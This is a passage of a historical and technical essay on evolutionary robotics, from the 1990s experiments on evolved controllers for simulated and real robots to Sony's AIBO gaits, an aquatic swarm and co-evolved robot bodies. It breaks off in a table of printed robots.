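# Evolutionary robotics: evolving robots instead of designing them, and why it worked on narrow tasks but not general ones

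## What it means to evolve a robot, and why people proposed it

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve robots instead of designing them. A computer generates a set of random candidates, scores how each one behaves, discards the poor ones, and makes altered copies of the better ones. It then scores the new set and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times. Researchers usually evolve the robot's controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In some experiments they also evolve the robot's body, or morphology, meaning its parts, joints, motors and sensors. The field took shape in the early 1990s, and groups at the University of Sussex and at EPFL in Lausanne were among the first.

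Researchers in evolutionary robotics have since produced some striking machines but very few general-purpose ones. The reasons matter mostly to roboticists, but they are also relevant to AI systems that change their own code, training or design to perform better, because such systems would also make changes and keep the ones that score well.

### The loop

The search procedure is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by changing and combining those with better scores. Each candidate has a genotype, a stored description (typically a string of characters or numbers), and a phenotype, the controller or robot that the computer builds from that description. The rule for building the phenotype from the genotype is called the encoding. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015), a review of the field's first two decades, divides scoring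 into four steps: building the phenotype, putting the robot in its environment, letting it act for a while, and computing a number from what it did. One run through these steps is a trial, and the formula that produces the number is the fitness function.

An early experiment shows the whole cycle. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) wanted a simulated wheeled robot to find the middle of a round room and stay there. The room had black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The robot had two driven wheels, six touch sensors and two light sensors that each registered only the average brightness of a patch of the view.

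The experiment started with 60 random genotypes. The computer decoded each into a robot and gave it eight trials of 100 time steps, starting from random positions that were mostly near the wall. At every step the robot scored points for its position, with the most at the exact centre and none close to the wall. A perfect score would have been 100, but because the robots always started some way from the centre, the best they could score in practice was about 75 to 85. The fitness of a genotype was the *worst* of its eight scores, because the best or the average could overrate a controller that had been lucky in its starting positions.

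The computer then selected parents by ranking the 60 genotypes and giving the higher ranks a larger share in the next generation. The top genotype's expected share was nearly eight times the average. Pairs of parents exchanged segments of their strings (crossover), and mutation then flipped a little under one bit per genotype on average. The computer also copied the best genotype unchanged into the next generation. The new 60 genotypes went through the same trials, and the run ended after 100 generations.

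That comes to 48,000 trials, which took about 24 hours on a workstation of the time. A physical robot needing one minute per trial would have had to run nonstop for over a month, which helps explain why most researchers evolve in simulation and then move the result to hardware.

Evolution worked some of the time. Cliff and colleagues ran populations in batches of eight. Typically, three to five of the eight became only moderately better than the random genotypes they started from, and the rest scored close to the maximum. The fittest robot drove to the centre and then spun on the spot.

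Mutation and crossover produce variants without any estimate of whether they will help. Most are useless, and only selection sorts the good from the bad afterwards. This is called blind variation. Informed variation uses a prediction of what will help. The prediction might come from an engineer who has seen the robot veer left, or from a gradient, which is a calculation of how to change each number in a controller to improve the result.

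### What a small neural network controller is

The controllers in the Sussex experiment were tiny neural networks, made of units joined by connections. Each unit added up the signals that reached it. It put out 0 if the total was below a lower threshold and 1 if it was above an upper threshold, and in between the output rised in proportion to the total. The thresholds were 0 and 2, so a total of 0.5 gave an output of 0.25, ignoring some random noise that the researchers also added. Each network had one input unit per sensor and four output units, two per wheel. Subtracting one of a wheel's outputs from the other gave its motor signal, which ranged from −1 (full speed backward) to 1 (full speed forward).

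The random networks at the start had one or two hidden units between their inputs and outputs. The genotype listed which unit connected to which, and whether each connection passed a signal on or acted as a veto that silenced its target. Evolution could add, remove and rewire units, but in these runs it could not change the strengths of the connections, which the researchers had fixed at one. A small part of the robot's body evolved along with the controller, because eight bits set how wide the light sensors' view was and how far apart they pointed.

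The fittest network had three hidden units. Cliff and colleagues traced its circuits and found that it steered by sight alone, although the fitness function contained no term for vision. They also found that a unit that had begun as a touch input was now helping to process visual signals. A human designer would probably not have wired it that way.

Neural networks became the usual controllers for practical reasons. Doncieux and colleagues point out that the networks accept raw sensor readings, produce low-level motor commands, and can in principle approximate any function, or any dynamical system if the connections form loops. But a random search may not find a suitable network even if one exists.

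Reinforcement learning also develops a controller by trial and error, but it adjusts one controller using the rewards received at each step. If an action leads to more reward than the algorithm predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations; if it leads to less, the algorithm makes it less likely. A standard evolutionary algorithm would use only the total reward from the trial, ignoring which actions earned it. Reinforcement learning still has to try random actions to find out what they lead to, but it uses the results to determine how to change the controller.

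### Narrow tasks and general ones

Finding the centre of that room is a narrow task because the conditions are fixed and the trials differ only in the robot's starting position and the noise. In a general task, such as clearing the table in a kitchen the robot has never entered, the objects, places or instructions vary beyond those met in training. The line between narrow and general tasks is not sharp. One of the Sussex controllers evolved in a single arena but also worked in a wide range of other circular arenas, which shows some limited generality.

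Cliff and colleagues planned to go further, with a series of increasingly hard tasks. The robot would first move toward an object, then avoid obstacles, find doorways, and explore a maze and return to a particular place in it. Then it would navigate and interact with a changing world. The last task was to do all of this while someone arbitrarily reversed the direction of the motors.

### Earlier versions of the idea

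The comparison between building a machine and evolving one is about as old as the computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would have to keep trying others. Turing noticed that this process resembled evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

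Turing also expected this process to be faster than natural evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and he thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter would not have to rely on random mutations, because anyone who could trace a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it. Turing made this case for informed variation some forty years before the Sussex experiments. He still thought a learning machine should probably contain a random element, because very many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher and a random search might find one sooner than a systematic search would.

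Engineering students in Berlin were the first people to apply mutation and selection to physical objects. In June 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, working with Peter Bienert, mounted a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and tried to find the shape with the least drag. As Rechenberg (2000) describes it, the plate had six strips and five joints, and each joint had 51 settings, which makes 345,025,251 possible shapes. They already knew that the best shape was flat, so they could check whether the method found it. According to a blog history of the field, *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), they did everything by hand, tossing chips marked plus and minus to decide how to change the joints, measuring the drag, and keeping the new shape only if it had less drag. Critics had predicted that such a method would take years, or even millions of years. The plate was practically flat after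 300 generations in the first run and after 200 in later runs.

The search needed to test so few of the 345 million shapes largely because most shapes that are a bit flatter also have a bit less drag, so small improvements add up. The problem was not trivial, though. Adjusting one joint at a time had left the plate stuck in an S-shaped fold, and changing all the joints together got it out.

Schwefel worked out part of the theory in his 1965 diploma thesis, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises. Suppose an object has *n* adjustable settings and nobody has a formula for its quality, so it has to be measured. An experimenter who wants to follow the gradient needs at least *n* + 1 measurements to estimate it for a single step of length *s*. Progress per measurement is therefore at most *s*/(*n* + 1), or about 0.333*s* with two settings. Random changes, kept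 only when they help, need one measurement each, and Schwefel calculated that they make an average progress of 0.342*s* with two settings. The advantage is very small, but it grows with the number of settings. It depends on the gradient taking many measurements to estimate, so the comparison must be redone where a computer can calculate the gradient directly, as it can for many neural networks. The thesis also found that a search using random changes of a fixed size could get stuck at points that were not even local optima, so later versions varied the step size.

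Schwefel went on to evolve a jet nozzle in hardware because no simulation of one existed. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes how the team assembled the nozzle from conical segments. Mutation could duplicate or delete segments as well as change their diameters. The resulting nozzle performed well and had a shape the page describes as strange.

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, had developed a similar loop by the mid-1960s and called it the genetic algorithm. His candidates were strings of ones and zeros, and he considered mating more important than mutation. Holland (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms*, blamed the poor results of earlier attempts on their reliance on mutation alone, although the Berlin plate is a partial counterexample. To mate two strings, the computer lines them up, picks a random point, and swaps everything to one side of it.

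Mating should help if good solutions contain good fragments. A string of six symbols can be cut in five places. Only one of those cuts separates a useful pair in the first two positions, while all five separate a pair at opposite ends. Compact, useful fragments therefore tend to survive mating and spread, and evaluating a few thousand strings tests a far larger number of fragments at the same time. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work, acknowledges that how far real adaptive systems follow these principles is still in dispute.

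Holland acknowledged that mutating the text of an ordinary computer program usually produces something that is no longer a valid program, so someone first has to devise a code in which small changes make sense. But the idea was very attractive because natural selection would spare programmers from specifying in advance every feature of a problem and how to handle it.

### The argument of 1993

The same attraction drew the Sussex group, who turned it into an argument about the future of robotics. The best hand-built robots of the time came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rodney Brooks and his colleagues wired up one simple behaviour from sensor to motor, debugged it, and then added another as a layer on top. Even with this method, Cliff and colleagues argued, a designer can hardly foresee every interaction between the layers, particularly as some interactions run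 through the outside world. For example, one behaviour may turn the robot, which changes what its sensors register and sets off a different behaviour.

The design of a robot's hand largely determines how hard it is to control. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of two hands. One has 20 degrees of freedom and is hard to control. The other is a bag of granular material with a vacuum pump, which grips by stiffening around an object and is easy to control.

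The Sussex researchers' next premise was that complexity can grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, without counting groups of three. They inferred that hand design would run into trouble as robots became more sophisticated, and that designers would have to automate the process.

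This step is shakier because an engineer doesn't have to deal with every possible interaction, and much of engineering consists of keeping parts from interfering with each other. Doncieux and colleagues note that engineers often "fight" interdependencies to keep a design modular. This may sacrifice some performance, but it also limits the rapid growth in interactions on which the argument depends. The Sussex group also hedged here, declining to rule out manual design entirely.

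They chose evolution in particular because natural evolution is, they wrote, "the existence proof for the viability of this approach, given appropriate resources". The qualification about resources is important. Animals show that variation and selection can produce capable bodies and nervous systems, but not that 60 genotypes and a day on a workstation are enough to do it. The paper itself mentions that life has had four billion years.

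Even if hand design failed, evolution would not be the only alternative. Cliff and colleagues considered other ways of automating the work. They rejected symbolic planning as computationally intractable, and "for the time being at least" they set aside systems that organise themselves from a blank start, because newborn animals already have basic behaviours. They planned to let evolution shape learning later. This was a reasonable bet in 1993, but they had not ruled out a controller that learns the details of a structure people design.

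If every part of a robot affects every other, a random change to one part is likely to upset the rest, so the interactions that make robots hard to design should also make them hard to evolve. The Sussex group proposed evolving robots gradually. They would keep a population of similar genotypes, let the genotypes lengthen only in small steps, and search for adaptations of a robot that already worked instead of searching the space of all robots.

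They concluded that evolution could be expected to replace design by hand. They set no date, but people can still test the prediction. As robots need more complicated behaviour, hand-designed controllers should stop improving and evolved ones should outperform them.

### Brooks's warnings

Brooks's paper *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992) came out of a 1991 conference, when nobody had yet evolved a controller for a physical robot. Brooks was in favour of trying, and most of the paper is about how to do it. By 1993, Cliff and colleagues knew of one success, a six-legged walker whose gaits human observers had scored by eye. Experiments on the small wheeled Khepera robot soon followed.

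He thought programs that worked well on a simulated robot would almost certainly fail on a real one, because real sensors and motors behave in ways that are very hard to simulate. He also thought researchers who did not keep checking against hardware might spend their effort on problems that do not exist outside the computer. The Sussex group shared some of this worry. They added noise to their simulation, based it on observations of a real robot, and doubted that simulation would remain viable in the long run. They had also built a camera that moved around a model town on an overhead gantry, so that evolution could use real images. Yet they wrote at the end of their paper that "we do not foresee significant problems in transferring from simulations to real hardware".

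Brooks also pointed out that in nature, the existence proof for this approach, the nervous system and the body evolved together. Simple bodies had simple nervous systems, and at each stage the search covered only modest additions to an animal that already functioned. A roboticist who evolves a program for a finished robot loses that advantage, because the search has to cover all the sensors and motors at once. Brooks proposed ways to recover some of the advantage artificially.

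He also estimated that, to compete with programs written by hand, evolution would have to produce programs 10 to 100 times more complex than any evolved program yet reported in any domain. He thought the existing techniques would need considerable extension to do this.

Part of Brooks's remedy was a better representation, since the language used to write candidate programs limits what a search can find. He proposed evolving programs in a high-level language made for robot behaviours, so that each random change would affect a meaningful piece of the program. Cliff and colleagues agreed that the representation mattered but argued for using the lowest-level parts available, because high-level pieces build in the designer's prejudices and make the effects of a mutation more abrupt. They answered the objection that this would take enormous populations and very many generations by saying their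 simulations had shown otherwise. Those simulations had produced a network with three hidden units that could find the middle of a room, which was far smaller in scale than what Brooks was discussing.

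## Controllers evolved for a fixed body: the demonstrations on real robots

In 1992, Brooks worried mainly that a program evolved in simulation would fail on a real machine. Researchers could avoid this problem by running every trial on a real robot. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, were among the first to do this from start to finish without human intervention. The robot's body stayed fixed, and evolution changed only the numbers in its controller.

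### Driving around a corridor

The robot, Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 grams. It has two wheels that can turn in either direction and eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Each sensor emits infrared light and measures how much bounces back, so its reading rises once an object is within 4 or 5 cm. Khepera was also tough enough to run for weeks, even though random controllers spend much of their time driving into walls. Floreano and Mondada thought most robots of the time would have broken down under this treatment.

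They put the robot in a closed loop of corridor with sharp corners. The loop measured about 80 by 50 cm on the outside, and the corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide. A cable linked the robot to a workstation that ran the neural network and the evolutionary algorithm.

The network had no hidden units. Each of the eight sensors fed both motor outputs, for a total of 16 connections. Recurrent connections at the outputs made each motor command depend partly on the previous one. A genotype held 20 numbers, which leaves four for the recurrent connections and the outputs' thresholds. Evolution could change these numbers but not the wiring.

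A run began with 80 genotypes made of small random numbers. Each controller drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for 5 seconds so that the next controller would not start in a good or bad position left by the last one. A generation of 80 trials, at 29 seconds each, took about 39 minutes. After selection and crossover, each number had a one-in-five chance of changing by a small random amount. A run of 100 generations took 65 hours for 8,000 trials. The Sussex simulation of 1993 ran about 16 times as many trials per hour.

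At every step the computer scored the robot with this formula, and the fitness was the average over the trial:

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

All three quantities run from 0 to 1 and are measured by the robot's own wheels and sensors, so scoring needs no human observer. V is the average speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction, so a robot that sits still scores 0. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, taking direction into account. It is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. The square root penalizes even gentle curves, since a difference of 0.04 lowers the score by a fifth. The reading of the most active sensor is i, so 1 − i shrinks as the robot nears a wall.

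Here is the score each of three imaginary robots would get for one step. A speed of 0.6 is about what the evolved robots reached in open stretches, and the other values are illustrative.

| Robot | V | Δv | i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Drives straight, hugging a wall | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027 |
| Drives straight, well clear of the walls | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432 |

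Because the factors are multiplied, a robot can't make up for a very low value on one with high values on the others. The formula doesn't include a term for going round the corridor, but the corridor is a closed loop, so a robot that drives fast and straight and keeps off the walls ends up doing laps.

In the first generations, most controllers made the robot turn in place. The best robots crept forward at about 2 mm per second, and whether they hit a wall depended mostly on where they started. By about generation 50, the best drove smoothly, completed whole laps and never touched the walls. The remaining generations only made them faster. Floreano and Mondada repeated the run many times with the same result.

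The robots' top speed settled at 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80, and it stayed there even when the researchers continued a run to 200 generations. They attributed this to the sensors, which the controller read only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would have travelled 24 mm between readings, and in the narrowest passages it had only about 12 mm to spare on each side. Nobody had specified which end was the front, but in every run the robots soon began driving with the six-sensor side forward, because those that went the other way tended to get stuck in corners.

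The best controllers also worked among objects of other shapes, colours and textures, in full sunlight, and on other Kheperas with slightly different sensors. These controllers did better than a simple hand-designed one in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. That design stalls when matching sensors on the left and right are equally active, because the commands cancel out. The evolved robots escaped such stalls because their motor commands also depended on what they had just been doing. This is a rather weak comparison, though, because a designer who watched the robot stall could presumably have fixed it by giving it a slight preference for one side.

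### Homing that nobody specified

The corridor formula describes the desired behaviour fairly closely. In a second experiment, published in 1996 as *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada simplified the formula and made the robot's surroundings richer. They wanted to see whether a more complicated behaviour would appear without anyone describing it.

The new arena was a 40 by 45 cm box in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, and the floor within about 8 cm of that corner was black. This black patch represented a battery charger. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot passed over the patch. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first.

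The controller now had twelve inputs: the eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor for the brightness of the floor and a reading of the battery level. These fed five hidden units with recurrent connections, and the hidden units fed the two motors. That makes 60 connections into the hidden units, 25 among them, 10 from them to the motors and 7 thresholds, or 102 numbers in total. The population was 100.

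The fitness formula was V(1 − i), without the term for driving straight, so a robot could score well at each step by spinning in the middle of the arena. It scored nothing on the black patch. But the computer added up the score over the robot's life and divided by 150, so a robot whose battery died after 50 steps could get at most a third of the maximum, while one that recharged in time could keep scoring for three times as long. Selection therefore favoured recharging, although the formula had no term for the charger, the light or the battery.

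The run lasted ten days and 240 generations, and the researchers went into the room only to replace blown bulbs. The best robot of the last generation drove around at nearly full speed and returned to the charger when about a tenth of its battery was left, less than two seconds before it would have run out. It then immediately turned and left. When the researchers started it from four places near the charger, it avoided the black patch if its battery was full and went straight to the patch if the battery was nearly empty. With the lamps off, it ended up circling in the middle of the arena once its battery ran low.

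Floreano and Mondada also measured the activity of the hidden units while the robot stood at different points in the arena. One unit's activity varied smoothly with the robot's position and depended on which way the robot was facing. They called this a map and compared it, loosely, to the cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular place. The same unit became more active as the battery ran down, though nobody had designed it to respond to either position or battery level.

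Nobody specified homing, but the experimenters had set up nearly everything that made it worthwhile. They chose a battery that lasted 20 seconds, marked the charger with a light, and gave the robot a sensor for the floor and another for the battery. From a few starting positions, the robot still missed the charger on its first approach, usually by a few millimetres.

Adding small round obstacles to the arena caused more trouble. With the obstacles present from the start of a run, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. The researchers then added the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger. This run took almost 1,000 hours, and the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions. The researchers wrote that this result raised a serious question about how well their method would scale to harsher environments.

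### The cost of a trial on hardware

Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. Khepera's real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, and they estimated that the same run with real charging would have taken something like six years. Forty minutes is 120 times the simulated battery's 20 seconds, so the ten-day run would have taken 1,200 days, or a little over three years, without charging. Half an hour of charging for every 40 minutes of driving brings the total to nearly six years.

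The time a run takes on one robot is roughly the number of generations, times the population size, times the number of trials per candidate, times the length of a trial including the reset. A faster computer doesn't reduce any of these. More ambitious behaviour tends to increase several of them at once, because a long task needs a long trial, a varied task needs more trials per candidate, and a harder task probably needs more generations.

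*Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots* (Mataric and Cliff, 1996) questioned whether the approach was feasible. Cliff was one of the Sussex researchers who had argued for evolving robots three years earlier. Mataric and Cliff used the 65-hour corridor run to illustrate how slow evolution becomes when every trial happens in real time, according to *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997). Jakobi doubted that the approach could scale up to behaviours that need thousands or millions of generations. At 39 minutes per generation, a thousand generations would take 27 days and a million would take 74 years.

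Jakobi added some practical problems. The experiment needs a way to measure fitness and return the robot to its starting position without human help. The robot needs continuous power, and a cable is not always possible. Machines also break, especially when random controllers batter them for days. Evolving in simulation avoids these problems but brings back the problem of moving the result to hardware. Mataric and Cliff also doubted that accurate simulations of complicated robots would be any quicker.

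### Telling a triangle from a rectangle

Vision was one reason to put up with slow trials, because cameras were much harder to simulate than touch or infrared sensors. The Sussex group used its overhead gantry to evolve visual behaviour in the real world. The robot is a cylinder 15 cm across that hangs from the gantry's frame, and motors on the frame move it as if it had two wheels (Husbands, Harvey and colleagues, 1997, *Artificial Evolution*). A camera inside points down at a tilted mirror, which rotates to face the way the robot is heading. The gantry solved several of the practical problems, since it could run for long periods without tangled cables and always had a record of the robot's position.

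The camera produced 64-by-64-pixel images, but the controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches. Evolution set the size and position of the patches, so a small part of the robot's sensing evolved along with its controller. It also set the network's wiring, including the number of hidden units. As in the earlier simulation, the researchers fixed every connection strength at one.

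They used a population of 30 and gave each candidate four trials of about 25 seconds from different starting directions, counting only the worst trial. These trials add up to at most 50 minutes of driving per generation, but a generation took about an hour and a half, so much of the time evidently went on other things.

The researchers set the tasks in stages. They began with copies of a single random genotype, chosen because it did something vaguely interesting. The first task was to approach a wall covered in white paper, and very fit robots appeared in fewer than ten generations. The researchers then replaced the paper with a narrow strip, and within six more generations a robot could find it. This robot also followed a moving target, although no trial had included one.

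For the last task, the researchers put up a white triangle and a white rectangle of the same height and base width. A robot gained points for approaching the triangle and lost points for getting close to the rectangle. After about 15 more generations, some robots went to the triangle from all four starting positions. The best one still did so from many other starting points and when the researchers moved the shapes. Jakobi reports that this task took 36 hours.

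The winning controller used only two of its three patches. The robot turned when both were equally bright and drove straight ahead when they differed. The patches were positioned so that this rule made the robot lock on to the sloping edge of the triangle and drive toward it. An engineer would probably not have thought of this solution first. But it only distinguishes a sloping edge from a vertical one, which was enough in a dark arena with two white shapes. There is no reason to expect it to pick out a triangle in a cluttered room. The arena was not perfectly controlled, however, and the brightness of a single pixel could fluctuate by up to 13% even when the robot stood still.

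### Gaits for Sony's robot dogs

The best commercial result came from a problem that people had already reduced to a modest number of settings. In the late 1990s, Sony was preparing to launch AIBO, a robot dog for entertainment, and its engineers needed ways for it to walk and run. They had made two crawls, which covered 5 and 6 metres per minute, but they wanted a dynamic gait, in which the robot relies on its motion to stay upright. The two candidates were a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and a pace, in which legs on the same side move together. Their hand-made pace sometimes moved the robot backward, and they never got a trot to work.

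In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop gaits for a prototype of Sony's robot dog. Sony's software already had a function that turned 61 parameters into smooth, repeating foot movements. The team fixed some parameters and tied others together, leaving 20 for the algorithm to vary. These included the position of the body, the path and speed of the swinging legs, and the stiffness of the motors. The gaits used no sensor feedback while the dog was moving.

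The dog carried out the trials itself, in a walled pen with a strip of coloured cloth at each end. It turned to face one strip, measured the distance to it, ran for seven seconds, and then measured its distance and angle to the strip. Its score was its speed multiplied by a measure of how straight it had run. If it fell over, it scored zero and got up using a hand-written routine.

The same settings could score quite differently from one run to the next, so each candidate had three runs, which took about two minutes. Even then, a gait that had scored well because of a faulty distance reading could stay in the population and keep producing poor offspring, so the team retested each gait after it had been a parent four times.

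The computer generated random gaits until it had a population of 30 that did not make the dog fall over. For the pace gait, this took 84 attempts. After 330 evaluations of two minutes each, about 11 hours in total, the best pace gait covered 10.2 metres per minute. The best trot reached 6.5, although the dog dragged a third leg and the gait was not truly dynamic.

These gaits often worked less well on another surface, or on another dog of the same model. To evolve a gait Sony could sell, Hornby and colleagues moved to the production model and laid six plastic rods across the carpet, so that a dog that didn't lift its feet would trip. They ran evolution three times with the rods and three times without. Each run took 500 evaluations and about 25 hours. They then tested the best gait from each setting on four surfaces with three dogs. The gait evolved with the rods was faster on all four surfaces.

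Another evolutionary run, started from one of the better gaits, produced a trot of 9 metres per minute. The trot passed Sony's quality tests and shipped with the first consumer AIBO, which sold more than 10,000 units according to an award entry by Hornby and colleagues.

This was a success by a commercial standard, and the evolved gaits beat the ones that Sony's engineers had made by hand. Comparisons with other automatic methods came later. But people had done much of the work in advance. They had written the function that produced the foot movements, chosen which parameters to vary, and set each one's starting range from their experience of tuning gaits by hand. Evolution only had to find good values for a few dozen parameters at most. Random changes can do this well when even a mediocre gait moves the dog a little and a slightly better one moves it a little further, as with Rechenberg's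 plate.

### Boats on open water

Most evolved controllers never left the laboratory. A group in Lisbon evolved one that did, to control a swarm, meaning many simple robots that coordinate without a central computer. Evolution suited this problem because it is hard to work out by hand which rules for a single robot will produce the desired group behaviour.

Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, built ten motorboats, each 60 cm long and costing about €300. The boats had a compass and satellite positioning, and broadcast their positions to each other every second. Every boat ran a copy of the same neural network, which received the direction and distance of a target point, the distance to the nearest boat in each of four directions, and the distance to the boundary of the permitted area. The network's two outputs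 set the boat's speed and turning.

The team evolved the controllers entirely in simulation, with an algorithm called NEAT that changes the wiring of a neural network and the strengths of its connections. The simulator was simple. It was based on measurements of one real boat and didn't model how water flows. To make up for this, the team added noise to the sensors, motors and currents, and varied the number of boats and their starting positions. Each controller's score was its average over ten simulated trials.

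The four tasks were going to a target point, spreading out, gathering together, and patrolling an area, and each had its own fitness function. In the first, the boats scored for reducing their average distance to the target. In every task the computer cut the score if any two boats came within 3 metres of each other. Evolving good controllers took up to 400 generations for gathering and about 100 for the other tasks.

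The team then tested the boats in a 300 by 190 metre basin connected to the river Tagus, in winds of 15 to 40 km/h. Each main test used eight boats. They visited a series of target points 40 metres apart, with a minute for each, and did not collide. They patrolled better on the water than in simulation, mainly because some of the real boats were faster than the simulated ones. When the team removed four of the eight boats mid-patrol and later added two, coverage fell and then rose roughly in line with the number of boats.

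The boats did less well at spreading out, which required them to get 20 metres from their nearest neighbours within 90 seconds. In simulation the typical error was about 1 metre. On the water the best of three controllers was off by about 2 metres, and the other two did considerably worse. The simulated boats had held their positions by circling slowly, but the real boats made larger circles and drifted away. Gathering depended heavily on chance, because a boat that started outside radio range could not find the others.

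Finally, the boats carried out a complete mission in which they travelled to an area, spread out, patrolled it while measuring the water temperature, gathered, and returned. Duarte and colleagues ran the separately evolved behaviours one after another on a fixed timetable, rather than evolving a single controller for the whole mission. They reported that it had become hard to write a fitness function for anything so complex. People therefore decided which behaviours to evolve and when to use each one. The team also noted that cameras or sonar would be harder to handle than the tidy distances and directions their controllers received.

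### The field's verdict in 2015 and 2016

Two reviews assessed the field at about this time. One was by Doncieux and colleagues in 2015, and the other, *Open Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (2016), was by Fernando Silva and colleagues, including several members of the team that built the boats. The verdict then was that researchers had mostly evolved controllers for simple tasks, and that most of these controllers were not competitive with ones designed by people.

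The experiments on real robots fit this verdict. The 1994 corridor controller had 20 adjustable numbers, the homing controller had 102, and the later search that produced Sony's fastest pace again had 20. The experiments show little sign of the growth in complexity that Brooks had thought necessary, or of the advantage over human designers that the Sussex group had predicted evolution would have on complicated behaviour. By 2016 evolution's clearest win over human designers was a gait for which engineers had already worked out how the legs should move, leaving only the settings open.

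## Evolving the body together with the controller

Khepera's wheels and AIBO's legs were finished before evolution began, so only the controller could adapt. Brooks had pointed out in 1992 that animals' bodies and nervous systems, by contrast, evolved together. A good body can also take over much of the controller's work, as the bag of granules does when it stiffens around an object. Roboticists call a joint search for body and controller co-design. It might produce robots that are easy to control and that no engineer would have thought of, but the search is much larger than for a controller alone.

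### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video of them swimming, walking, jumping, following a target and competing for control of a green cube. Sims intended the creatures for animation and virtual worlds and did not build physical versions.

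The genotype was a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node described a block's size, the joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far that joint could bend. Each arrow described where to attach the next block, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. To build a creature, the computer started at one node and followed the arrows, adding a block each time. If an arrow led back to its own node, the computer repeated the block up to a limit set in the genotype.

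This made genotypes compact. Suppose a "segment" node has an arrow to itself with a limit of four, and two arrows to a "leg" node, one of them mirrored. The two nodes then produce a body with four segments and eight legs, and a single mutation to the leg node changes all eight legs.

The controller was part of the same graph. Each node contained a small circuit, so every copy of a leg came with a copy of the leg's circuit, which could exchange signals with neighbouring parts. A few more neurons belonged to no particular part and could coordinate the whole creature. Sims allowed each neuron to evolve any of 23 functions, including comparisons, memory, and oscillators that produce a rhythm without any input, which made the neurons more versatile than the simple summing units of the Sussex robots. The sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light.

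A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest. About 40% of offspring were mutated copies of one parent, while the others combined the graphs of two parents. A trial lasted perhaps 10 simulated seconds. Fitness was essentially speed for swimming and walking, height for jumping, and, for following, the average speed toward a light that the computer placed in several positions. A run of 100 generations produced about 24,000 creatures, at 240 new ones per generation, and took about three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer.

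Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations and looked at the best creature from each, because a single population usually converged on one way of moving. Some swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, and others moved like snakes. On land, some creatures hopped, some crawled like inchworms, and some rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. The creatures evolved for jumping were less varied. Some light-followers reliably reached the light wherever it was, while others failed to turn when it lay in certain directions.

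All this was impressive for 1994, and it started from a random population with no hand-designed creatures. But the tasks were very simple, because the creatures moved over a flat plane or through uniform water and had little to respond to apart from the light and the cube. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review from 2001, described how several researchers had replicated Sims's results on standard PCs rather than a supercomputer, and in some cases extended them.

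### Robots from a printer

Sims had suggested limiting the genotype to creatures that someone could build. Lipson and Pollack did this in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), and also automated most of the building.

Their robots consisted of straight bars connected by ball joints, and artificial neurons. A bar connected to a neuron became a linear actuator, which grew longer or shorter as the neuron's output changed. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to anything.

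Evolution started from 200 empty robots with no bars and no neurons. A mutation could slightly change the length of a bar or the strength of a connection, add or remove a small bar or a neuron, split a bar in two, or attach a neuron to a bar. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a robot needs at least one actuator and a network whose output varies to move. The runs lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 trials, and the successful robots had around 20 parts.

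A program then turned the chosen designs into solid shapes with working joints, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. People snapped in the motors. Lipson and Pollack had built three robots by the time they published, and they compared how far each one moved in 12 cycles, correcting for the smaller size of the printed versions.

| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance when built |
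|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

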